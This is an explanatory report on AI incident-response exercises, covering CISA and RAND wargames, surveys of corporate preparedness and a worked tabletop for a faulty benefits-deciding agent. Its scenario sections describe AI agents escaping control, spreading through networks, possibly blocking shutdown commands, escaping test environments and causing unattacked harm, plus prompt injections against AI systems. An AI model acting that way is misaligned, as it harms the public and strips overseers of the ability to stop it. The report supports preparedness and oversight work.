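CISA's national exercise, Cyber Storm, began in 2006 and takes place every two years. CISA's review of the April 2024 exercise, *Cyber Storm IX* (2024), records more than 2,200 participants from over 200 organisations. They played for three days from their usual workplaces while a control cell at CISA's headquarters ran events. CISA says about a hundred planners gathered there.

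In the scenario, a fictional group called the NS9 Snakes exploited badly configured cloud services, mainly at food and agriculture companies. Players investigated, shared information and responded to simulated news and social media. The exercise never touches live systems, according to HSToday's *CISA’s Cyber Storm X Marks Two Decades of National Cybersecurity Preparedness Exercises*, so it tests coordination more thoroughly than it tests equipment.

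The planning took about 18 months and included five main meetings.

| Meeting | Date | Attendance | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept and objectives | 15 December 2022 | About 100 | Agree on the scope |
| Initial planning | 21 March 2023 | About 260 | Define what each organisation wants from the exercise |
| Midterm planning | 22 August 2023 | About 225 | Discuss the core scenario and start developing the adversary |
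| Master scenario events list | 12 December 2023 | About 250 | Settle the core scenario and put its events in order |
| Final planning | 12 March 2024 | About 200 | Check timing, expected responses and gaps |

The master scenario events list is the part most worth copying. It sets out the scenario's events in time order, and planners compare it with what they expect players to do. A small organisation can keep one in a spreadsheet, with a row for each inject.

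NATO divides the work similarly for its Cyber Coalition exercise. NATO and national planners write broad storylines, and each country adapts them to its own systems, according to The Irish Times' *‘There is real pressure’* (2026). Ireland chose to defend its energy sector in December 2026 because the electricity company ESB had sent 18 people, its largest team so far. Fitting the scenario to the people who will attend is sensible, as long as the organisers also try to get those who stay away to take part.

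CISA based the review on observers' notes, questionnaires and debriefs, and on comments from an immediate debrief called a hotwash and a later after-action meeting. The review, published in September 2024, has eight findings, each followed by recommendations. For example, many cloud customers had not realised how little of their data their suppliers could see during an incident. Customers of AI suppliers could make a similar mistake about which logs exist and who can read them.

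The recommendations are the weaker part of the model. Most address broad groups, such as "organizations" or "the federal government", and none in the consolidated list has a deadline. CISA cannot make hundreds of voluntary participants change their plans, so each one needs its own list of fixes. CISA planned a tenth exercise for autumn 2026, with about 2,000 participants. MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to set up a community of practitioners and may use tabletop exercises with it to find gaps in AI incident guidance.

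### A half-day exercise at a benefits agency

Suppose a benefits agency uses a supplier's AI agent to decide claims day and night, at 400 an hour. At 03:00 an update makes the agent misread one type of income. From then on, 3% of its decisions are refusals of people who qualify, and the rest are correct.

- Wrong decisions per hour: 3% × 400 = 12
- After 6 hours, at 09:00: 6 × 12 = 72
- Each further half hour: 6 more, or one person every five minutes

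The exercise tests whether the agency can stop the wrong refusals without cutting off everyone else. After a briefing at 08:30, play runs in real time from 09:00 to 11:30, followed by half an hour each for review and assigning fixes. The agency, the supplier and the regulator sit in separate rooms. Participants know that the agent refuses about 100 claims an hour and that staff can decide 60 an hour by hand, but they don't know about the fault.

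| Time | Recipient | Inject | Decision it should force | Wrong decisions so far, if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Agency | Three people complain of refusals based on income they do not have. The approval rate is within its normal range | Whether this might be an incident | 72 |
| 09:30 | Agency | A caseworker rechecks 20 random overnight decisions and finds no mistakes | Whether to stand down or keep checking | 78 |
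| 10:00 | Supplier | Engineers find that the 03:00 update also went to four other customers. The account manager wants legal approval before releasing logs | Whom to warn, and what to hand over now | 84 |
| 10:30 | Agency | The head of operations warns that a full stop would leave 340 people an hour without a decision | Whether to stop all decisions or only refusals | 90 |
| 11:00 | Regulator | A charity forwards 11 refusal letters and says the agency has not replied | What to ask the agency, and how soon it must answer | 96 |

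The 09:30 inject offers little reassurance because, with 3% of decisions wrong, a random sample of 20 would contain no mistakes 54% of the time (0.97^20). A careful team would notice that every complaint concerns a refusal and check only refusals. Since 12% of refusals are wrong, a random sample of 20 would have a 92% chance of including at least one mistake. The facilitator should have results ready for either sample.

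The 10:30 inject makes participants weigh the harm from the agent against the harm from stopping it. Stopping it completely leaves 340 people an hour waiting, because staff can handle only 60 of the 400. If the agent keeps approving claims and staff check only the refusals, the queue grows by 40 an hour. On these figures the second option is better, provided that somebody also checks a sample of the approvals, since people who receive money by mistake rarely complain.

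Some teams will act before an inject arrives, so planners need alternative versions of it. If the agency has already stopped the agent by 10:30, the head of operations can instead report on the queue and ask when the agent will restart. If the regulator cannot attend, a former official could play the part, but the agency would not learn how quickly the regulator responds.

### Scoring it

The targets below are based on staff being able to recheck 20 refusals in 20 minutes. A team that becomes suspicious by 09:15 can therefore have a result by 09:35 and declare an incident by 09:45. The results are for an invented team.

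| Measure | What counts | Target | Result | Wrong decisions by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Somebody says refusals may be wrong and orders a check | 09:15 | 09:20 | 76 |
| Declare | The incident commander opens an incident and sets its severity level | 09:45 | 10:20 | 88 |
| Stop | No refusal goes out unless a person has approved it | 10:00 | 10:50 | 94 |
| Notify | The regulator receives a first notice of the known effects | 10:30 | 11:10 | 94 |
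| Correct | A named person has a list of refusals to recheck and authority to pay | 11:30 | Not done | 94 |

Ten more people lost their benefits because the agency stopped 50 minutes late. The longest delay was the hour between suspecting an incident and declaring it, so the agency should first look at what evidence its incident commander needs to make that declaration. The regulator heard from the charity before it heard from the agency, which is a separate finding.

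The team could not have prevented most of the harm, because 72 of the 94 wrong refusals happened before the first inject. Even a team that met every target would have ended with 84 wrong refusals. A better overnight check might therefore help more claimants than a faster meeting, so the review should cover overnight checks even though the exercise began at 09:00.

By 10:50 the agent had refused about 780 claims. Rechecking them at 60 an hour would take 13 hours, far longer than the exercise, and the same staff also have to handle new refusals. The supplier's logs could shorten the list by showing which claims involved the misread income, so a delay in releasing them prolongs the harm even after the agent has stopped.

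Speed alone is a poor measure of performance. A team that switched off the agent at 09:01 would have stopped it quickly, but it would have no evidence and 340 more people would be waiting every hour. Loth links injects to the accuracy of decisions as well as to how quickly people detect and escalate a problem. The observer should record what the team knew at each decision, since a reasonable choice can turn out badly.

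### When to switch something off

The benefits team said at 10:50 that it would hold all refusals, but nobody changed anything in the system. The agent may have no setting that separates refusals from approvals.

A tabletop discussion is enough when the uncertainty is about people, such as who may declare an incident, whom the supplier will talk to, or whether two agencies read a rule the same way. Staff need to operate the system during the exercise when the plan depends on a stop mechanism, a rollback, a backup or manual work. Response times also need testing. Research by the software company Elastic, which MeriTalk cites, found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection. If participants only say they would revoke a credential "immediately", the exercise hasn't tested whether they could do it within eight minutes.

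The tabletop discussion should usually come first, as FedScoop recommends, so that people agree on responsibilities before they work on any system. The live drill can then start on a copy of the system. In the Cyber Coalition exercise, teams defend digital versions of their countries' systems against a NATO red team, and one of the two Irish teams lost control for 10 or 15 minutes before recovering. The Irish Times reports that about 1,800 people took part over seven days, most of them remotely. Few organisations could build anything similar, but many could copy one AI agent and its accounts.

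A copy may have different permissions from the real system, so staff should also test in production any stop they will rely on in an emergency. At the benefits agency, holding refusals for 15 minutes would delay about 25 claims, which staff could clear in less than half an hour. That small delay is worth it to learn whether the stop works. Before the drill starts, the agency should check that it can restore normal service and name someone who can end the drill. Where a stop could injure someone, as in a hospital, staff should test it on a copy or wait until the system is out of service for maintenance.

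### How exercises fail

Many exercises have no objective. Brian Donohue of the security company Daylight Security says in an IT Brew article by Hurley that people often hold an exercise because they heard it was a good idea, and end up playing "infosec Dungeons and Dragons" with no measurable outcome. Howard Foard, who runs exercises at the consultancy Booz Allen, starts by asking clients why they want one, and sets different objectives for different groups. Technical staff might practise the documented procedures and note where they improvise, while executives decide whether an incident is material to investors.

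An exercise can look more successful than it was when decision-makers are absent. If the director sends an assistant, the group tends to assume the director would have agreed. The facilitator should stop the clock only when somebody with authority decides, and record a failure if the group cannot reach such a person. Planned absences are useful because they test the deputy. Betsy Soehren Jones of the consultancy West Monroe, who runs exercises for utilities, has used an inject in which the chief information officer is stuck in a lift.

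An expert in ITPro's *Simulating attacks* says that exercises are of little benefit if they are too generic, too easy or unrelated to the organisation's actual risks. Planners who also run the system may unconsciously choose a failure that their controls can handle, so somebody else should choose the failure, perhaps from a red team's findings. Foard warns that the systems people use to coordinate may be unavailable during an incident. At the benefits agency, the facilitator could make the exercise harder by simulating this and banning the usual chat service from 10:00.

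Confidentiality encourages people to admit what they don't know, but it can also keep the lessons from those who need them. Under CoSN's guidance, what happens in the exercise stays in the exercise. Taken literally, this would prevent the benefits agency from telling its supplier that the request for logs had stalled. A better rule keeps who said what confidential but lets participants share the findings. CISA takes a similar approach with Cyber Storm, naming the participating organisations but generally attributing observations to groups such as cloud customers.

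Lawyers may also restrict who can read an exercise report. *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, published in The National Law Review, suggests that lawyers direct some reports on real incidents to preserve legal privilege. If they direct exercise reports for the same reason, the organisation should ask them how to give engineers a separate list of fixes, since the engineers may not be allowed to read the report itself.

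If nobody is responsible for a fix, the same problem is likely to reappear in the next exercise. The National AI Centre limits each session to one to three actions that staff could realistically make progress on within a few months, which is more useful than a long list. Completing an action does not show that it worked, so FedScoop's contributor recommends repeating the relevant test. She works for a company that sells such testing, but the advice costs little to follow. The benefits agency could let its duty manager declare an incident after one confirmed wrong refusal, then run a second exercise in which the agent wrongly approves claims. Participants would face the same decision but could not simply repeat their first answer from memory.

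## What the exercises held so far have found

Most public accounts of AI exercises come from US agencies and research institutes, and most describe officials handling a national crisis. Much less is known about how companies practice responding to failures of their own AI systems.

### Two exercises and a playbook

In 2024 CISA held the federal government's first tabletop exercise with industry on AI security incidents. More than 50 AI experts met for four hours at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, from agencies such as the FBI and the NSA and companies such as OpenAI, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services. They worked through how their organisations would share information and coordinate a response to a cyber incident involving an AI-enabled system.

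A second exercise that year, in San Francisco, simulated an incident in the financial sector. CISA used it to test a draft of its AI playbook with AI companies and with infrastructure operators that were adding AI to their systems, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. CISA published the finished playbook in January 2025. Of the AI exercises described here, this one led most directly to something that other organisations can use.

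CISA wanted to find weaknesses in company and government response plans, but its page on the exercises gives no results, such as which handoffs failed, how long decisions took or what the second exercise changed in the draft playbook. Both exercises and the playbook covered only cyber incidents. If one scenario had resembled the PocketOS deletion, participants might have noticed that they had no agreed way to report harm by an agent that nobody had attacked.

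### When nobody knows who attacked

RAND's Infinite Potential is the largest series of AI crisis games. Most of the games concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could match people at any intellectual task. The game closest to incident response is Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times over two months from spring 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes what happened.

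Players took the roles of the cabinet-level officials who advise the US president in a national security crisis. Each game lasted two hours, required no preparation and had two turns:

1. **A cyberattack** hits robots, drones, driverless vehicles, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and reports of similar attacks arrive from around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible.
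2. **A week later,** players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows what they want.

The players' preferred response depended on who or what they blamed. If China had attacked, they wanted to deter or pre-empt further Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait, but if an AI agent had escaped, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks. Mobilising against China while asking for its help would be very hard.

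Some players therefore suggested steps that would make sense whoever was responsible: strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to stop dangerous robots and vehicles. This list is probably the most useful result of the games, because a government can prepare all three before it can identify an attacker. It also fits the advice that a company should set an incident's severity by its visible effects and work out later who or what gave the instruction.

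The Hugging Face intrusion took about a week to trace to OpenAI's agents, which supports the concern about attribution that RAND's players raised. The players also waited a week in game time, but a briefing then gave them the answer. Facilitators should withhold the answer in some future games, since real officials may have to act without ever being sure who or what was responsible.

In all four games, players wanted to shut down the machines most at risk, but did not know which machines those were or whether the government could shut them down. They relied on the government's list of critical infrastructure sectors, which is too broad to identify the specific pumps or vehicles to stop. They expected to need help from the manufacturers, some of them foreign. Some players also wanted physical switches built into the machines, because an agent that controls a machine's software might block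 a remote command.

Participants disagreed about the public's role. Some thought the danger might justify asking civilians to destroy risky machines, while others feared that people would destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former US officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One of the 12 players in the third game had government experience, and all the players in the fourth were current or former officials. Smith and colleagues combine the results of the four games, so readers cannot tell whether the officials chose differently from the analysts. That comparison would have been valuable because officials would have to respond to a real incident.

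Many players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue agent. But the scenario's writers had decided how far the agents would spread, so this conclusion follows largely from the scenario. It doesn't show how likely such a crisis is, or how a government would cope with one it noticed earlier.

Smith and colleagues plan to run the scenario again with players who have some of the missing tools, such as a fast way to attribute the attack. This would be a better test than repeating the original game. If players who know the culprit still cannot agree on a response, faster attribution alone would not solve the problem.

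### Needs that recur across the games

By the time RAND published its first report on the series, it had run 52 games with nine scenarios, according to Girven, who works on the series. Players had spent more than 1,400 hours in them, which works out at about 13 players per two-hour game. RAND has since published reports on several overlapping sets:

- **Loss of control.** RAND ran 26 games between June 2025 and February 2026. The five scenarios were Cyber Surprise, Remote Control, Business and Civil Society, and two about energy, one set in Europe and the other on the Korean Peninsula. Players had to respond as public trust, the economy and technical control of AI came under threat together.
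- **Economic disruption.** A different set of 26 games ran from April 2025 to May 2026, as RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on economic and societal impacts explains. It also includes the Business and Civil Society scenario.
- **Europe.** RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on its European games covers 17 that took place in Europe or used European scenarios between October 2025 and February 2026.
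- **Societal conflict.** Seven two-hour games took place between June 2025 and April 2026.

Because these sets may share games, adding up the totals would probably count some of them twice.

In the societal conflict games described in RAND's *Infinite Potential* report, China runs an influence campaign that exploits Americans' anger about AI taking jobs and their fears about its safety, and physical attacks on AI facilities follow. The players, who included former federal officials, academics, law students and RAND researchers, struggled to distinguish protest from foreign influence, and a computer intrusion from a physical attack, quickly enough to choose a response. They also found that state and local officials might face the campaign first, without clear contact with federal agencies or much understanding of the AI systems involved.

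The players concluded that the campaign worked mainly because people already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because its messages were convincing. If they are right, a company that hides an incident could make the next emergency harder to manage, since fewer people would believe official advice. But the players were judging a fictional public, so the games do not show how real people would react.

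RAND's European branch ran another three exercises with UK AISI and Mila, a Canadian research institute. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer had government funding, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, another developer released the weights of an equally capable model with few safeguards, which removed governments' influence over the first developer.

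The officials had no agreed threshold for treating cyberattacks as a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They did not know which critical systems were most exposed, and they relied on the developer's own assessment of its model. Acting against that developer would also have meant admitting that the government had backed a dangerous product.

They found that giving practical information to the most exposed organisations was more useful than issuing broad public warnings or staying silent. A hospital, for example, can act on a message that names the software under attack and the setting to change.

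In Two Moonshots, the first scenario RAND wrote up, China announces a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year, while an American company claims to have reached it already and asks for government support. The scenario includes no attack. Girven reports that over six games, players needed a credible way to check such technical claims.

The table shows needs that recurred in the reports.

| What players needed | Games in which it came up |
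|---|---|
| Working arrangements with AI companies before a crisis | Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots, societal conflict, European cyber misuse, economic disruption |
| A way to examine AI systems or check developers' claims | Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots, European cyber misuse, economic disruption |
| Channels for acting with other governments | Robot Insurgency, societal conflict, European cyber misuse, economic disruption |
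| A fast way to establish who or what was responsible | Robot Insurgency, societal conflict |
| An agreed trigger for emergency measures | European cyber misuse, economic disruption |

The repetition is weaker evidence than it looks, because RAND designed the games and its own researchers often played in them. In Robot Insurgency, notetakers looked specifically for issues, capabilities and playbooks, so the game was almost certain to produce a list of missing capabilities and playbooks. The same few needs also appear in scenarios as different as a cyberattack and mass unemployment, which is more informative.

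Evidence from outside the games also supports some of these needs. Services Australia, for example, depended on OpenAI to explain what its agent had done in the Medicare portal. Somani and colleagues studied preparations for loss of control and also found that a trigger for an emergency was missing, although their study also came from RAND.

A separate series of games called Intelligence Rising, in which players explore possible futures for AI development, provides similar evidence on international cooperation. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on facilitators' experience of running 43 of these games over four years. It concludes that races to develop AI are destabilising and that cooperation between countries is crucial to avoiding a catastrophe. This evidence consists of facilitators' judgments about long-term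 strategy, so it supports building international channels but is little help in deciding what those channels should do in the first hours of an incident.

### Rehearsing a failure or an attack

Several exercises advertised as being about AI rehearse a cyberattack by a human enemy who has AI. One example is the US Army's AI TTX 2.0 (Jamison, 2026, *Army Hosts AI Cyber Exercise With Industry Leaders*), which brought 14 senior cybersecurity executives to the Pentagon for half a day on 27 April 2026. In the exercise's scenario, a future crisis in the Indo-Pacific, an adversary used AI to attack faster than people could respond, and the executives had to come up with AI tools for the defence.

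The Army planned to test the resulting ideas within 30 to 90 days, a firmer follow-up than most exercises have. An earlier exercise in 2025 had already led to Project ARIA, a programme to put AI tools into use. But the participants included companies that sell such tools, and the aim was to speed up the Army's adoption of AI. An exercise with that aim is likely to result in recommendations to buy AI and unlikely to cover what happens when a defensive agent goes wrong.

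Members and staff of two US House committees rehearsed a similar crisis at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. SC Media's *Lawmakers simulate AI-backed cyberattack* describes a scenario in which suspected Chinese attacks hit American ports, freight railways and airports during a confrontation over Taiwan in 2027. Participants had to decide which networks to defend first, how to work with private operators and how much escalation to risk. The attackers also used prompt injections against AI systems, so the exercise touched on AI as a target as well as a weapon.

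A simulation in Washington on 8 April 2025 used a scenario closer to an AI failure. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) reports that participants received ambiguous intelligence that a leading AI laboratory might have lost control of a system. They then learned of infrastructure weaknesses, signs of foreign interference and the possibility that China had discovered AGI. Participants played US agencies, including the CIA and the State Department, as well as foreign governments.

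One participant said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these events. The institute does not say how many people took part or what they decided, but it did say that the results would inform its next research on loss of control. In February 2026 Mariami Tkeshelashvili and colleagues published the institute's report on warning signs, which includes the indicators and warning levels described above. Tkeshelashvili had co-hosted the simulation, so the exercise probably influenced the report, though nobody has shown which parts came from it.

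The table sorts the exercises by what went wrong in each scenario.

| Exercise | What happens | What it rehearses |
|---|---|---|
| CISA, 2024 | A cyber incident involves an AI-enabled system | An AI security incident |
| Robot Insurgency | Agents attack and spread with nobody directing them | An AI failure that first looks like an attack |
| Institute for Security and Technology | A laboratory may have lost control, and foreign powers may be involved | A possible AI failure |
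| Societal conflict | China exploits anger about AI, then attacks AI facilities | A state attack |
| European cyber misuse | Criminals use a model for cyberattacks | Misuse of a working model |
| US Army | An adversary attacks at machine speed | An AI-assisted attack |
| Congress | Suspected Chinese hackers disrupt transport | An AI-assisted attack, with some attacks on AI |

All of these exercises can reveal slow decisions and missing contacts. But a team that rehearses only AI-assisted attacks does not practise stopping an AI system that its own organisation depends on. It may also get no practice at asking a supplier for transcripts, working without the system for a week or deciding whether an agent is safe to restart. Those were central problems in OpenAI's 2026 incidents, and a business like PocketOS would face some of them on a smaller scale.

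Players in Robot Insurgency could not have practised them fully either, because they represented the president's advisers rather than the company that had built the agents. An exercise that put a developer, a cloud provider and a government in separate rooms would fill part of this gap.

### What companies rehearse

NDTV reports, citing Axios, that OpenAI runs preparedness exercises in which its teams work through scenarios. AI companies are considering possible events such as a group of agents escaping from an internal test environment or someone finding a new way to misuse a public model. A spokesperson said OpenAI does not treat the scenarios as inevitable.

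Much of the planning NDTV describes concerns how the public and politicians would react after a major incident. Executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies are privately discussing this and want to influence any laws that follow. A company needs a communications plan, but rehearsing a congressional hearing does not test whether its engineers can stop an agent. NDTV gives no dates, participants or results for OpenAI's exercises, so outsiders cannot judge whether the exercises would have helped in June 2026, when responders let the ExploitGym run continue.

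Many more ordinary companies use AI than regularly rehearse AI incidents. ISACA, a professional association for IT security, auditing and governance, published its *State of Cybersecurity* survey on 22 September 2026. Hinton (2026) reports in *Adopted, Not Rehearsed* that 87% of security teams use AI, but only 8% of respondents said their organisation regularly runs exercises specific to AI. Almost half said their organisation had no playbook for AI incidents or that they did not know of one.

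Hinton also gives figures for Europe, and The New Indian Express' *Most Indian firms lack AI-specific cyber incident response plans* gives those for India.

| | Worldwide | Europe | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | Over 1,800 | 494 | 147 |
| Run AI exercises regularly | 8% | 5% | 21% |
| Include AI in wider cyber exercises | 17% | Not given | 20% |
| Plan to run AI exercises | 16% | Not given | 13% |
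| Have run none | 64% | 71% | 49% |

The worldwide figures add up to 105%, so some groups must overlap. Presumably some people who said their organisation had run no exercises also said it planned to start. The 71% is the European figure, but Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds* applies it to organisations in general.

The 8% is roughly 145 people. If ISACA had drawn its sample at random, the margin of error would be about 1.3 percentage points. India's 21% is about 31 people, with a margin of nearly seven points, which still leaves it well above the worldwide figure. Hinton suggests that the gap between Europe and the world may reflect sampling. With samples this size, chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, but a difference in who chose to answer could easily produce one of three points.

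Neither account explains how ISACA recruited its respondents. They are individuals, so several could work for the same company. A security specialist may also not know about a drill that the AI engineers ran. ISACA has an interest in showing that companies are unprepared, because it owns the institute behind an AI maturity model that it recommends to them. The survey is good evidence that regular AI exercises were uncommon among these respondents, but its 8% figure is not a reliable estimate for all companies.

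Exposure of sensitive data through AI systems featured in 24% of AI-related exercises, AI-assisted phishing or fraud in 23%, and misuse of generative AI by staff in 21%. Another concern is that none of these scenarios requires a team to stop an AI agent acting on its own.

In another ISACA survey (2026) of more than 3,400 professionals in security, auditing, privacy and related fields, 56% did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident. Only 12% said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI and tested it regularly. The 12% and the 8% are compatible because a company can test a shutdown without holding a full exercise.

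Insurers could encourage more drills. Hinton notes that cyber insurance applications ask about response plans and tabletop exercises, but that insurers wrote the questions for conventional incidents. A company can truthfully say that it has tested its plan without ever having rehearsed an AI failure. If insurers separately asked when staff last stopped an AI system and how long it took, companies would find it harder to answer by citing an internal policy document.

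### Whether practice improves a response

A single exercise, without a comparison group, is enough to show that an organisation has a problem to fix. For example, the duty manager may be unable to reach the supplier, or three officials may each think that another has the authority to order a shutdown. The European officials' trouble in agreeing whether they faced a crisis is a finding of this kind, and it holds even if a model like FlowGPT never exists.

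Exercises are less reliable when their format removes a problem that responders would face in a real incident. In RAND's games, an expert briefs everyone on the crisis at the start of each turn, so players could not discover a weakness like the one in the Medicare case, where OpenAI's warning went to the wrong inbox. An exercise could reproduce that failure if the facilitator sent the first warning to an obscure address and waited to see who read it.

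Confidence in an organisation's defences is a poor substitute for testing them. TechTarget's *The incident response mistake 73% of leaders make* reports on a survey of 600 senior security decision-makers by Sygnia, an incident response company. It found that 99% worked for organisations with a formal response plan, but 73% said they would not be fully ready to carry it out in a major attack. SecurityBrief reports that 78% of security leaders in a study by SimSpace, which sells cyber training, were highly confident in their defences, while scores in its exercises were as low as 30%. The lowest score doesn't show how a typical team performed, and both companies benefit if customers feel unprepared.

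It is harder to show that practice improves a team's response. Smith and colleagues report what players discussed but not how quickly or how well they decided, and the study had no comparison group of players without practice. Comparing companies that run drills with those that do not would be misleading, because the companies that run them may also have larger security teams and better logs, and so might respond faster even if the drills had taught them nothing.

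Lessons from other fields apply better to live drills than to discussions. A pilot in a flight simulator uses much the same controls as in the aircraft, so an instructor can time the same manoeuvre before and after training. Staff who revoke an agent's credentials on a copy of their system do something similar. Officials who discuss a rogue AI agent for two hours may learn whom to call, but they have not practised a task that could be timed this way.

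A fair test would randomise which organisations practise first. Suppose a group of companies volunteers for training. Half hold an exercise now, and a month later all of them face the same unannounced drill, in which they must contain a faulty agent within 30 minutes. The other half then get their exercise, so nobody misses out.

The number of companies needed depends on how much practice helps. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the approximate totals are:

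| Succeed without practice | Succeed with practice | Companies needed |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 194 |
| 30% | 70% | 48 |

More than 200 organisations took part in CISA's Cyber Storm IX exercise, so a study of this size is realistic. The study would measure performance in a drill rather than in a real incident, and a month is too short to show how soon people forget what they practised. Repeating the drill a year later, after some staff had changed jobs, would help show how often a company needs to practise.
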